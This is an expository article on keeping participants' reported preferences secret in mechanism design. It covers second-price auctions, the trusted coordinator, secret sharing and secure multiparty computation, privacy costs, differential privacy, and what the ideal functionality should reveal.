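# Keeping reported preferences secret in mechanism design with secret sharing and secure multiparty computation

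## Mechanisms, truthful reports and the trusted coordinator

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making joint decisions when each person knows their own preferences and acts in their own interest. Auctions, elections, schemes that match doctors to hospitals, and procedures for dividing land among heirs all follow such rules. Usually someone collects the participants' reported preferences and works out the result, and that person learns far more than the result reveals. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have known how to compute the result without this person. Each participant splits their report into pieces that individually reveal nothing, several parties compute on the pieces, and only the result is revealed.

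A *mechanism* is a rule that maps participants' reports to an *outcome*, which specifies who gets what and who pays what. A participant's *valuation* gives the worth of each possible outcome to them as a number. Their *report* is the valuation they submit, which may not be the true one. In an auction of a single lot, a bidder's valuation reduces to one number, the most they could pay without making a loss, and their report is the bid.

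A good rule applied to false reports can still produce a bad decision, so designers look for mechanisms that give nobody a reason to lie. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let v(x) be the worth of outcome x to some participant, payments included, and let f(r, s) be the outcome when that participant reports r and everyone else reports s. The mechanism is strategyproof if

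v(f(v, s)) ≥ v(f(r, s))

for every participant, every true valuation v, every alternative report r and every s. Because the inequality holds for every s, participants need not guess what the others will do. A majority vote between two options meets the condition, since a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. Elections among three or more candidates do not, unless one voter dictates the result or chance plays a part.

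### The second-price auction

The textbook example of a strategyproof mechanism is the sealed-bid second-price auction. Each bidder submits one bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a lot at 30, 50 and 40 and bid those amounts. The second bidder wins and pays 40, for a gain of 10.

The second bidder cannot do better by changing the bid. Bidding 45, 60 or 600 changes nothing, because the third bidder's 40 sets the price. Bidding below 40 gives the lot to the third bidder and reduces the second bidder's gain from 10 to zero.

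The third bidder, who values the lot at 40, loses and gains nothing. Any other bid below 50 would also lose. With a bid above 50, the third bidder would win but pay 50 for something worth 40. The first bidder could also win by bidding above 50, but at a loss of 20. Bidding 45 would raise the winner's price from 40 to 45 but gain the first bidder nothing.

The general argument is short. Let v now be a bidder's true value for the lot and m the highest rival bid. A bidder who wins gains v − m, and a bidder who loses gains 0. The bid appears in neither figure; it only selects between them. Bidding v selects whichever is larger, because v beats m exactly when v − m is positive. (If v equals m, both figures are zero and the choice makes no difference.)

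Whether bidders do best by bidding truthfully depends heavily on the payment rule. Suppose three bidders value a lot at 30, 50 and 40. If winners paid their own bids, the second bidder would gain nothing by bidding 50 and would do better with 41, provided they could guess that the next bid was 40. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) shows that in this kind of auction, when N bidders draw their values independently and uniformly from a range that starts at zero, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their true value. A bidder with two rivals should therefore offer two thirds of it. Vickrey also asked whether charging the third-highest bid would be better than charging the second-highest. It would not, because the third bidder in the example could then offer 55, win, pay 30 and gain 10 by lying.

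Strategyproofness guarantees only that no individual can gain by misreporting alone. If the second and third bidders agree that the third will stay out, the price falls from 40 to 30. Vickrey explicitly excludes such collusion from his argument.

Stamp dealers used second-price auctions before Vickrey, whom economists long credited with inventing them. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traced the rule to an 1893 mail sale by Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts. In 1897, a New York dealer explained it to customers with an example in which the offers for a lot are $1.60, $2 and $10. The $10 bidder gets the lot for $2.10, one bidding step above the second-highest offer. By one collector's estimate, at least several hundred stamp companies ran such sales before Vickrey's article appeared.

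### What the coordinator knows and could do

The proof assumes that 40 was the second-highest bid. In a sealed auction the bidders cannot see this, so they rely on a *coordinator*, the party that collects the reports and computes the outcome, such as an auctioneer. Naor, Pinkas and Sumner pointed out in *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design* (1999) that the theory of auctions and mechanisms almost always assumes this party is trustworthy, meaning that it receives every report, applies the rule correctly, and does not otherwise use or repeat anything the reports contain.

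Mechanism design also tends to give the coordinator more information than the outcome requires. Under the revelation principle, whatever a mechanism achieves with self-interested participants, another mechanism can achieve by asking for their valuations and making the truth their best answer. Designers therefore feel free to study only these direct mechanisms, in which everyone sends the coordinator a complete valuation. An open ascending auction reveals less. If three bidders value the item at 30, 50 and 40, the first drops out at 30 and the third at 40, and the sale ends without anyone learning that the second would have gone to 50. A sealed second-price auction reaches practically the same result with a single message from each bidder, but the coordinator learns that the second bidder's valuation is 50.

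A dishonest coordinator can misuse the bids in several ways. The simplest is to invent a rival bid of 49 and charge the winner 49 instead of 40. The winner still makes a small gain and cannot detect the fraud. Naor and colleagues described a slower version, in which the coordinator runs the auction honestly, remembers the winning bid, and sells the next identical item with a minimum price just below it. A coordinator who learns that a lot is worth more than expected can also back out of the sale or pass the bids to a competitor. Some frauds hurt the seller instead of the bidders. Vickrey worried about an agent who runs the sale on a seller's behalf and conspires with the top bidder. The two show the top bid to the runner-up, who then knows that a protest would not win the lot, and pay the runner-up to keep quiet while the price drops to the third-highest bid, here 30.

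Jeff Purser, who ran stamp auctions in the 1980s, told Lucking-Reiley about an elderly customer who trusted him with high mail bids. With a bank loan due the next day, Purser billed the customer the full amount of every bid. He recalculated the invoices only after his wife objected.

Vickrey proposed that bidders deliver their bids to a "trustworthy holder", who would certify them and hand them all to the seller at once, and that the winner be allowed to see the second-best bid. This prevents anyone from slipping in a fake bid late, but the seller still sees every bid, and everybody also has to trust the holder.

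### Splitting the coordinator's job

Cryptography offers another solution, in which no single party ever holds the reports. The first technique it uses is *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces called *shares*. Anyone with enough shares can rebuild the number, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. The minimum number of shares needed is the *threshold*. Suppose the second bidder splits the bid of 50 among three *servers*, parties that hold shares and compute on them, with a threshold of two. Any two servers can together recover the bid, but a single server's share would have been equally likely if the bid had been 30 or 3,000.

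*How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) requires that every possible value of the secret remain equally likely to anyone with too few shares. It opens with the example of eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme, which uses points on a random curve, gives each scientist one share no longer than the secret. George Blakley devised a different scheme in the same year.

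Secret sharing alone only stores the bids safely. To find the winner, someone would still have to combine the shares, and that person would again be a coordinator. *Secure multiparty computation* (MPC), a protocol by which several parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only that result, removes this need. In the auction, the servers would compare the bids while they remain in shares, and combine shares only to reveal the outcome, which is that the second bidder wins and the price is 40.

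Cryptographers define "learn only that result" by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary, perfectly trusted party. This party, called the *ideal functionality*, receives all the inputs, computes the result, gives each participant their part of it and forgets everything. Its description specifies exactly who learns what. A real protocol is secure if nobody can learn more, or do more damage, by attacking it than they could with the trusted party in charge.

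The result of an MPC protocol can itself reveal private information. If everyone hears that the second bidder won at a price of 40, the third bidder recognises the price as their own bid and can infer that the first bidder bid no more than that. An honest auctioneer who made the same announcement would reveal just as much. MPC also does not make anyone tell the truth, since the protocol accepts a false report just as a trusted party would. Andrew Yao noted in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) that a protocol cannot stop people from behaving as if their private number were a different one, and can at most ensure that they have no other way to cheat. A strategyproof mechanism removes the reason to lie to an honest coordinator, while MPC replaces that coordinator.

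### Who might cheat, and how many

The protection MPC offers depends on how the parties who run it behave. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. In the auction, a semi-honest server would compute the correct price but keep every message it received, and perhaps later compare them with another server's. A *malicious* party may also deviate from the protocol, for instance by sending a false share to try to move the price from 40 to 49, or by ceasing to respond halfway through. Many protocols assume an *honest majority*, meaning that fewer than half of the servers collude. With three servers, this means that no two of them work together.

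In *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson introduced the semi-honest participant, which they called passive. Their example is a voter who respects the majority's opinion, and so has no wish to corrupt the count, but wants to discover who voted for whom. They proved that a group can evaluate any efficiently computable function as if a trusted party had done it, even if any number of members are semi-honest or a minority are malicious. The proof assumes that certain one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. On their web page for the result, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, they explain that without an honest majority, dishonest players can halt the computation before the honest ones receive their answer, but the others detect who did it.

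A year later, *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) dropped the assumption about hard functions. Its protocols compute directly on Shamir shares and require only that every pair of parties has a private channel. They preserve secrecy even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, as long as fewer than half of the parties are semi-honest colluders, or fewer than a third are malicious. Three servers can therefore tolerate one that is semi-honest, but tolerating a malicious one takes four. Neither limit can be improved in that setting. For example, two people who each hold a private bit cannot find out whether at least one of the bits is a 1 without one of them leaking something more. David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently reached essentially the same results.

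### First meetings with economics

Yao already had in mind uses that an economist would recognise as mechanisms. One was a committee vote in which no member learns another's opinion. Another was the sale of a house, in which the seller and buyer each choose a bargaining strategy in private. A function of the two strategies determines whether there is a deal and at what price, and neither side learns more about the other's strategy than the result implies. But for well over a decade, most people considered general protocols of this sort too slow to use.

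Naor and colleagues tried to change that view, using auctions as their test case. They kept the auctioneer and added a second organisation, the auction issuer, which prepares a scrambled program for computing the result. The auctioneer runs the program on encrypted bids and learns who won and at what price, but not the most the winner was willing to pay. Neither organisation can read the bids alone, but the two could do so together. Working out the winner took a few seconds on a 1999 computer. The same design also covers double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers bid, and the matching of doctors to hospitals.

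A year later, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin used cryptography to remove the trusted party from a problem in game theory. In many two-player games, both players can expect to do better if a neutral mediator privately suggests a move to each. Their method lets the players do without the mediator.

Felix Brandt's *Social Choice and Preference Protection* (2003) named the combined subject the "preference protection problem". The problem is to run a mechanism correctly without a trusted party while keeping each participant's preferences secret from the others. Brandt presented it as a third problem alongside two that economists already had: finding a fair way to aggregate preferences and getting people to reveal those preferences truthfully. Brandt wanted the participants to do the computing themselves, with no outside servers and no limit on how many of them might collude. This is impossible for mechanisms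 in general if opponents have unlimited computing power, but every mechanism has such a protocol under the usual assumptions that certain computational problems are hard.

In Brandt's protocols, participants expel anyone they catch cheating and start again, so the mechanism must make sense for any number of people. A participant who quits at the last moment may see the outcome before the others do, unless someone with no reason to leave early, such as the seller in an auction, collects the final shares and publishes the outcome. General protocols of the time were also slow because they worked on single bits, and Brandt left the design of efficient protocols for particular mechanisms as an open problem.

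## Why participants hold back when lying cannot improve their outcome

Strategyproofness guarantees only that lying cannot improve a participant's outcome within the mechanism. In an auction, that outcome is who gets the lot and who pays what. The guarantee does not cover harm after the auction. Other people who learn a participant's report can use it against them, and the harm may exceed what the participant gained from the auction.

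In the earlier second-price auction with bids of 30, 50 and 40, the second bidder wins, pays 40 and gains 10. Suppose the lot is a quarrying licence, the winner must rent machinery from the only supplier in the area, and the supplier finds out the winning bid. The winner has already spent the 40, so the supplier can bargain over the full 50 that the licence is worth, and raises the rent by 15. The truthful bidder ends up with 10 − 15 = −5 and would have done better not to bid. A bid of 42 would also have won at a price of 40. If the supplier raises the rent by only 3 after learning of a bid of 42, the bidder ends up with 7.

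The lower bid carries no risk here. With the two rent increases fixed, the outcome depends on the highest rival bid. If it is below 42, both bids win at the same price, and bidding 42 leaves the bidder 12 better off. If it is between 42 and 50, a bid of 50 wins a licence worth at most 8 more than its price and then loses 15 to the supplier, while a bid of 42 loses the auction and costs nothing. If it is above 50, both bids lose. So 42 does at least as well as 50 whatever the others bid. Strategyproofness was meant to give that advantage to the truthful bid, but Vickrey's proof, though still correct, does not account for the rent.

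### Who could use a report

Few sellers used sealed second-price auctions, though stamp dealers were an exception. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) attributes this to fear of cheating and especially to bidders' reasons for not revealing the truth. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2026) quotes their account of businesspeople's worries. A firm that wins an oil lease must then deal with drilling contractors and rig owners. The winner of a coal lease needs railroads and buyers for the coal, and a construction company needs subcontractors and labour unions. All of them would like to know exactly how much the winner can concede. Competitors would like to know how much better the winner's technology is than their own.

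*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) gives the example of a government agency that invites bids for a construction project, awards it to the lowest bidder, and pays the winner the amount of the second-lowest bid. A contractor truthfully bids its cost of $100 million, and the second-lowest bid is $150 million, so the contractor stands to make $50 million. But if the agency opens the bids in public, every bank, union and licensing board that the contractor still has to negotiate with learns that the project has $50 million to spare, and the contractor will wish it had bid higher.

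Rothkopf and colleagues had shown in 1990 that when third parties capture a fraction of the gain that the bids reveal, bidders shade their bids until, on average, the whole captured amount comes out of the seller's pocket. A short calculation gives the size of the shading. Suppose three bidders draw their values independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and later negotiators take a fraction k of the gap between the winner's bid b and the price m. A winner with value v keeps

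v − m − k(b − m).

Raising the bid a little wins a few extra auctions, those in which the highest rival bid was just above b, and each of these is worth v − b. It also widens the visible gap in every auction that the bidder would have won anyway. Let F(b) be the chance that both rivals bid below b, and f(b) the density of the highest rival bid at b. The benefit and the cost balance when

(v − b) f(b) = k F(b).

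With two rivals and uniform values, F(b)/f(b) equals b/2, and the best bid is

b = 2v / (2 + k).

A bidder who values the lot at 50 should bid 50 if k is zero, about 44 if negotiators take a quarter of the gap between the winner's bid and the price, and 40 if they take half. At k = 1, the best bid is two thirds of the value, the same fraction that Vickrey found for three bidders when winners pay their own bids. The two cases match because a winner who hands over the entire gap ends up paying their own bid, part of it to the seller and the rest to the negotiators.

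The same formula covers a dishonest coordinator. An auctioneer who inserts a false bid of 49 between real bids of 50 and 40 takes nine tenths of the gap, and a bidder who expects this every time should bid about 34. Honest auctioneers also receive lower bids when bidders cannot check the price. Rothkopf and Harstad (1995), in *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, found that an honest seller will not choose the second-price format for a one-off auction. In their model of repeated auctions, a trusted seller who cheats whenever cheating is profitable eventually loses bidders' trust. Rothkopf warned that a trusted third party only partly solves the problem, because a seller who can roughly guess the top two bids can ask a friend to submit a real bid between them. Secure computation has the same weakness, since the servers cannot tell the friend's bid from a sincere one.

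Rivals can also exploit a bidder's reports from one auction in the next. Gao and Tang cite a 2018 model of repeated auctions by Dirk Bergemann and Johannes Hörner, in which minimal disclosure leads to an efficient result, while more disclosure also makes an inefficient result with low revenue possible.

Revealing a bid can embarrass the seller. Gao and Tang recount John McMillan's 1994 description of a New Zealand spectrum auction that revealed a large gap between what the winner was willing to pay and what it paid. The public blamed the government. In Rothkopf's construction example, officials would have to explain why they were paying $150 million to a firm that had offered to build for $100 million. Rothkopf expected such a gap to create political pressure to regulate the winner's market power, and bidders who foresee regulation may change their bids to avoid it. He thought this problem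 could outweigh everything else when a government sells very valuable assets, but could be minor when an industrial buyer has many suppliers competing over modest sums.

Private individuals may hold back because their reports can reveal personal information. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a community deciding where to build a hospital, where a strong preference for one site may reveal a medical condition. The paper adds that people may also care how a report affects their self-image. Hiding the report from others would not address that concern.

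### Privacy as a cost

To analyse such motives, economists and computer scientists add a term to what a participant wants. In place of the worth of the outcome alone, v(x), the participant maximises

v(x) − c,

where c is the *privacy cost*, the harm the participant expects from what others learn. Writing it this way assumes that people trade privacy against other goods at a fixed rate. The cost can be negative, because some information is flattering.

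Chen and colleagues stress that c depends on the mechanism and the other participants' reports as well as the outcome. Suppose candidate A wins an election. The result reveals nothing about your vote if the rule ignored it, but reveals your vote completely if the rule copied it. This dependence makes design harder, because a designer ordinarily takes people's utilities as given when choosing a rule, but here every change to the rule also changes the utilities.

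In the quarry example, c was 15 after a bid of 50 and 3 after a bid of 42. If servers compute the auction on shares and reveal only the winner and the price, the supplier learns after either bid that the licence is worth at least 40 to the winner. If this raises the rent by 2, both bids leave the bidder with 8, and the lower one no longer has an advantage. The bidder does best to bid 48, the value of the licence minus the extra rent.

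Secure computation can prevent the harm caused by exposing reports, but not the harm caused by the outcome itself.

### Differential privacy

The usual measure of how much an outcome reveals about one person comes from research on publishing statistics about databases. A mechanism M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every participant, every two reports r and r′ that this participant could make, every set s of reports from the others, and every possible outcome o,

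Pr[M(r, s) = o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(r′, s) = o].

No single report can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If an observer knows everyone else's report and initially thinks you are equally likely to prefer A or B, seeing the outcome can make them at most about 52.5% sure of which you prefer.

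A mechanism whose outcome depends on the reports must use randomness to satisfy differential privacy. In the second-price auction, the second bidder wins with probability 1 after bidding 50 and with probability 0 after bidding 20. The definition would require 1 to be at most e^ε times 0, which is false for every ε. Designers therefore add random noise, and sometimes accept a slightly worse outcome in exchange for privacy.

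Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar observed in 2007 that differential privacy limits what a participant can gain by lying, because one report barely changes the probabilities of the outcomes. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and ε is at most 1, switching from one report to another changes a participant's expected payoff by less than 4ε. The same bound limits what a participant can lose by lying. As Chen and colleagues recount, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz pointed out that participants might then lie simply to protect their privacy.

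### A truthful mechanism that stops being truthful

Participants may still hold back when a mechanism is both strategyproof and differentially private. *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* (Xiao 2012, first posted in January 2011) gives an example. A town wants to place a hospital on a long street, and each resident wants it as close to home as possible. If the town picks the median of the reported addresses, nobody gains by lying. A resident who lives to the left of the median can move it only by claiming to live to the right of it, which pushes the hospital further away.

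Xiao makes this rule private by rounding the addresses to points on a grid, counting the residents at each point, adding random noise to the counts and using the noisy counts to find the median location. The resulting mechanism is still truthful and satisfies a slightly relaxed form of differential privacy. If the town also publishes the noisy counts so that other agencies can plan bus stops or schools, the hospital's location still follows the same rule, so lying still cannot improve it. The mechanism is also still differentially private, because the noise was strong enough to protect the whole list of counts.

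Now suppose that leaked information lowers a resident's utility, and consider a resident whose neighbours all live at the left end of the street. The chance that one report shifts the median shrinks exponentially as the population grows. But the report always adds one to some published count, and the information cost of reporting truthfully stays at least proportional to ε, however many people take part. In a large enough town, this resident therefore does better by claiming to live at the left end, whatever the true address. The problem arises because the town publishes the counts, when it could have announced only the hospital's location.

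Xiao's argument assumes that leakage from a truthful report lowers a participant's utility by at least an amount proportional to ε, and that a report unrelated to the truth causes no such loss. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, criticise Xiao's original measure of leakage for favouring reports of the second kind. In their example, Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he prefers rye or wholewheat. Bob is equally likely to prefer either and does not want her to know. By the original measure, an honest answer leaks one full bit of information, while an answer chosen by tossing a coin leaks none. But Alice hears "rye" half the time in both cases, and unless she knows that Bob tossed a coin, she will believe him.

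The quarry bidder gained from lying for a different reason. The supplier believed the bid of 42 and acted on it. Whether a lie protects anyone depends on what the person who sees it believes, and on whether a false belief does less harm than a true one.

### Mechanisms for participants who value privacy

Nissim and colleagues assume only that the harm a participant suffers from lost privacy is at most w·ε, where ε is the mechanism's privacy parameter and w measures how much the participant cares about privacy. In their simplest example, a publisher wants to know which of its magazines is most popular. Each reader names a favourite and receives a copy of it, and cryptography hides from everyone, including the publisher, which magazine went to whom. The publisher learns only the winner, which the mechanism picks at random, with each magazine's probability proportional to e^(εn/2), where n is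 the number of readers who named it.

A reader who names the wrong magazine receives the wrong magazine. Suppose the reader loses at least $3 this way and w is $10. With ε = 0.2, the privacy cost is at most $2, so lying would lose the reader more than it could save. The poll also remains accurate, picking the wrong winner less than 2% of the time if 520 readers prefer one magazine and 480 the other.

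Most mechanisms do not hand out such a direct reward for honesty, so Nissim and colleagues build one in. With a small probability δ, the mechanism ignores the reports and picks an outcome at random. It also holds participants to the choices that their reports imply. Suppose a seller of a digital good is choosing a single price. Anyone who reported a value at or above the price must buy, and nobody else can. A buyer who values the good at 0.7 but reports 0.4 will miss out if the random price turns out to be 0.5 or 0.6. On average a lie costs at least δg/S, where S is the number of possible prices and g is the least that a wrong choice can cost. It gains at most (w + 4)ε, of which wε is saved privacy and 4ε is influence on the outcome. Truth is therefore best whenever

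(w + 4)ε ≤ δg/S.

This condition requires a very small ε. With ten possible prices from 0.1 to 1, g is 0.05. If δ is 0.1 and w is 1, ε can be at most 0.0001. One price is then e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as another only if it would bring in extra revenue of 20,000 times the highest price. The method therefore suits only very large markets.

The guarantee that truth is a participant's best answer holds only up to a limit on w, which the designer sets. Participants above the limit still get differential privacy. Some limit is unavoidable, because Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth showed that if people's privacy costs can be arbitrarily high, nobody can both compensate them for their data and get accurate statistics. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) extended that impossibility to a much wider class of privacy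 preferences. How much someone cares about privacy can itself be revealing, because people may value it more when they have something to hide, so Nissim and colleagues protect w along with the ordinary report.

Chen and colleagues do without rewards but make stronger assumptions. In their model, each outcome has its own privacy cost, which is small if every report you could have made would have led to that outcome with nearly the same probability. This cost does not depend on your strategy, which avoids the sandwich problem.

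In the main example, an election between candidates A and B, the mechanism adds random noise to A's lead and declares A the winner if the noisy lead is high enough. It publishes the winner but not the tally. Suppose the noise and everyone else's votes are fixed. If lying would not change the winner, it gives the same outcome as honesty at the same privacy cost. If lying would change the winner, it elects the candidate you like less, and it reduces your privacy cost by at most twice the largest privacy cost that either outcome can carry. If your candidate's victory is worth $100 to you, honest voting is therefore best when there is enough noise to keep that largest cost to $50.

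The required amount of noise does not depend on how many people vote. On average, the noise disappoints on the order of 1/ε voters, whether the electorate has a thousand members or a million. The argument also holds in a landslide. When two thirds of voters favour one candidate, a single vote has almost no chance of tipping the result, but for the same reason the result reveals almost nothing about that vote.

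Payments are harder, because the amount one participant pays depends on what others reported. Chen and colleagues handle them in a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction by charging each participant for the loss they cause the others. They add noise to the totals and publish information about payments only for options that come close to winning. The proof requires very small privacy costs. If a group chooses between two options and each member values them in whole dollars up to $10, the designer must add enough noise to bring the privacy cost of any result down to about one cent. The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, so participants must accept a small risk of a larger loss.

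Chen and colleagues name several limits of their model. A slight change in what others believe can still have large effects, for example if a job applicant drops one place in a ranking and is not hired as a result. The model also ignores what other participants' reports reveal about you. If an observer knows that everyone in a precinct votes the same way, the result reveals every vote, but differential privacy does not count this as a loss.

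Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, doubt that the extra modelling is always necessary. They think that in many settings people would be content with differential privacy and would not lie to protect themselves further, because telling the truth is simple, working out a profitable lie takes effort, and lying may make them feel guilty. They object more strongly to the noise, because choosing a worse outcome at random could be unfair or unethical in a presidential election or in the allocation of kidneys. They show that if the other participants' preferences are unpredictable enough, that uncertainty can hide an individual's report without added noise.

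All these constructions rely on protection that secure computation can provide. Chen and colleagues assume that a trusted party runs the mechanism, and Nissim and colleagues assume that cryptography hides everything except the outcome. Xiao notes that a secure computation among the participants could replace the trusted party.

### Evidence from real bidders

Second-price auctions are rare, which fits the theory but cannot show how much privacy matters. Rothkopf gives twelve other reasons for avoiding the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves process, including tight budgets, the cost of preparing bids, and collusion. When reviewers asked which of the thirteen reasons mattered most, Rothkopf suggested that the question had no clear answer.

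In the same article, Rothkopf wrote that cryptography might solve the problem of exposed bids in a simple second-price auction, but he knew of no case where anyone had tried it. The Danish sugar beet auction took place less than a year later, in January 2008, with a different pricing rule, and its designers asked the farmers about confidentiality. Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor, was renegotiating its contracts with the farmers, and a farmer's bid reveals something about their finances and productivity. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues argue in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* that even if Danisco never misused the bids, the fear of misuse could have changed how farmers bid.

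In an online survey, 35% of the farmers agreed strongly that it was important to keep their bids confidential, and another 43% agreed. Only 3% disagreed, and 18% did not know. The farmers answered after they had submitted their bids, so the survey missed anyone who had stayed away from the auction out of distrust. It also measured attitudes rather than bids, and a farmer who risks nothing by agreeing that confidentiality is important can lose a good trade by shading a bid.

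The auction also offered no comparison, because Denmark had never had a nationwide exchange for these contracts. Testing whether secrecy changed the bids would require similar farmers to bid under the same pricing rule, with and without Danisco seeing their bids. It would also require knowing what the contracts were worth to each farmer. A laboratory experiment avoids the second problem, because the experimenter assigns each bidder a value and can measure how far the bid falls short of it.

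## Deciding what each party may learn

Before anyone can hide the reports, someone has to decide who should learn what from them. Designers record this decision in the ideal functionality, the imaginary trusted party that a secure protocol has to match. Its description lists every input, the rule that turns the inputs into results, and who receives which result. Brandt writes it as a single function

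f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ),

where participant i supplies xᵢ and learns yᵢ but nothing else. A seller who needs to know the result gets an output too.

A second-price auction always uses the same rule to pick the winner and the price, but the designer can choose who learns the result. The table shows three such choices for the earlier bids of 30, 50 and 40, and what the first bidder, who bid 30, can work out from each.

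| Version | The winner receives | Each loser receives | The first bidder can work out that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public result | the winner's name and the price | the winner's name and the price | the third bidder bid exactly 40, and the second at least 40 |
| Private price | the winner's name and the price | the winner's name | the second bidder bid at least 30, and at least as much as the third |
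| Private result | "you won" and the price | "you lost" | someone bid at least 30 |

The public result lets the first bidder work out the third bidder's exact bid, because the price is the highest losing bid, the first bidder knows it is not their own, and only one other bidder lost. In all three versions, the winner learns that one rival bid 40 and the other bid no more than that. The seller has to deliver the lot and collect the money, so they will normally need the winner's name and the price in every version.

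The description also has to settle matters that an auctioneer would handle on the spot. It needs rules for ties (for example, the lowest-numbered bidder wins), missing bids, and bids outside the permitted range. An auctioneer who opens a bid of 500 from someone who usually bids 50 might call to ask about the extra zero. Servers that hold only shares can at most check that the bid is within limits the designer set in advance.

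### When each participant learns only their own piece

Private outputs matter more when the outcome divides something up, because what people receive shows what they wanted. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (Salman, Tassa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of firms that share out advertising time and whose preferences could expose a planned product launch. Its protocol handles cake cutting, which means dividing a continuous resource such as hours on a machine. Each participant reports which stretches they want and values all the wanted hours equally. Under *restricted visibility*, each participant learns only their own piece, while under *full visibility*, everyone learns the whole allocation. The protocol can do either, since the parties who hold shares of a piece's endpoints can send those shares to its owner alone or broadcast them.

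Suppose a machine is free for ten hours. Ana wants the first four, and Ben wants the last eight. The protocol uses a rule that Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia published in 2010, which first serves the group that wants the fewest hours per member. Ana alone wants four hours, Ben alone wants eight, and together they want all ten, or five each. Ana is therefore served first and gets her four hours, and Ben gets the remaining six.

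Under full visibility, Ana learns that Ben received the last six hours and must have wanted them. Under restricted visibility, she sees only that she got everything she asked for. She can still infer that Ben wanted either none of her hours or at least four others, because otherwise she would have received less. Ben asked for eight hours and got six, so he knows that Ana wanted the two he didn't get.

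Careless delivery of the pieces could reveal more. The protocol cuts the ten hours wherever somebody's wishes begin or end, so Ana's piece consists of two intervals that meet at the end of the second hour. If she received them separately, she would learn that Ben's wishes begin or end at that point. Salman and colleagues therefore have the protocol merge the intervals into one block and send her only its outer endpoints. The protocol also sends every participant a message for each block, most of them empty, so that nobody can tell from the traffic who received what.

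A complete specification also lists the incidental facts that a protocol makes public. Salman and colleagues say their protocol may disclose only the final allocation, but the participants also learn the largest number of separate stretches that anyone wants, which they need to make all reports the same length. If Ana wants one stretch and the announced maximum is three, she knows that Ben wants three. Before the cake is handed out, the parties also open one bit for each interval or block of intervals, which shows whether a single participant takes all of it. Neither fact follows from a participant's own piece, so under restricted visibility both belong in the ideal functionality as outputs to everyone.

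Restricted visibility helps only while the pieces themselves stay out of sight. Once the advertisements run, every firm can see who got which slot.

### What the outcome gives away

A secure protocol hides everything except the outputs and whatever follows from them. In a second-price auction with two bidders, the winner pays the loser's bid, so no protocol can hide that bid from the winner. With three or more bidders, the winner learns one rival's bid but not whose it was. Bidders who collude can pool what they know. For example, if there are three bidders, the price is 40, and one loser tells the winner that they bid 30, the two of them know that the third bidder bid 40. The ideal functionality permits this, because the bidders could have the same conversation after an auction run by a perfectly trusted party.

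Participants can also choose their reports to extract information. A bidder who offers 600 is sure to beat ordinary bids and so learn the highest of them, which is the price they must then pay for the lot.

Parties can learn more from repeated auctions than from a single one. Suppose the third bidder skips a second auction and the other two bid the same amounts as before. The price drops from 40 to 30, and the winner now knows both rivals' bids. Sellers can learn in the same way. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) cites a 2022 lawsuit, *State of Texas v. Google*, which alleged that Google stored losing bids from its second-price advertising auctions and used bidders' past offers to set individual minimum prices for them. Secret sharing would have kept the seller from reading the stored bids. But a seller who sells to the second bidder every week could still raise the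 minimum price by 1 each time until the bidder refuses at 51. To prevent this, a designer has to restrict how the seller sets the minimum price or limit how often the same people bid.

### Adding noise to the outcome

Another remedy is to add noise to the outcome. Differential privacy limits how much one report can change the probability of any outcome, and it gives a way to calculate how much noise is needed. The standard method adds noise whose average size is the largest change one report can cause in the exact outcome, divided by the privacy parameter ε.

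Adding noise works well when the outcome combines many people's reports. In a poll of 10,000, one report changes a count by 1, so with ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of about 10 votes. It will alter the result only when the race is very close.

In a single auction with bids from 0 to 100, by contrast, one report can move the price by the full 100, for instance when the other two bids are 0 and 100. With ε = 0.1, the noise would average 1,000 in magnitude, ten times the highest possible price.

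A designer could accept weaker protection and add a random amount between −5 and 5 to the price. In a sale with two bidders, the winner would then know the loser's bid only to within 5. Because the noise averages zero, the winner still pays the second-highest bid on average, and truthful bidding remains best for anyone who cares only about average gains, though not for every draw of the noise. A bidder who values the lot at 42 and faces a rival bid of 40 may have to pay 45, which is worse than losing. Noise that changes who wins does more harm, because the lot sometimes goes to a person who values it less, and participants may then gain a little by lying.

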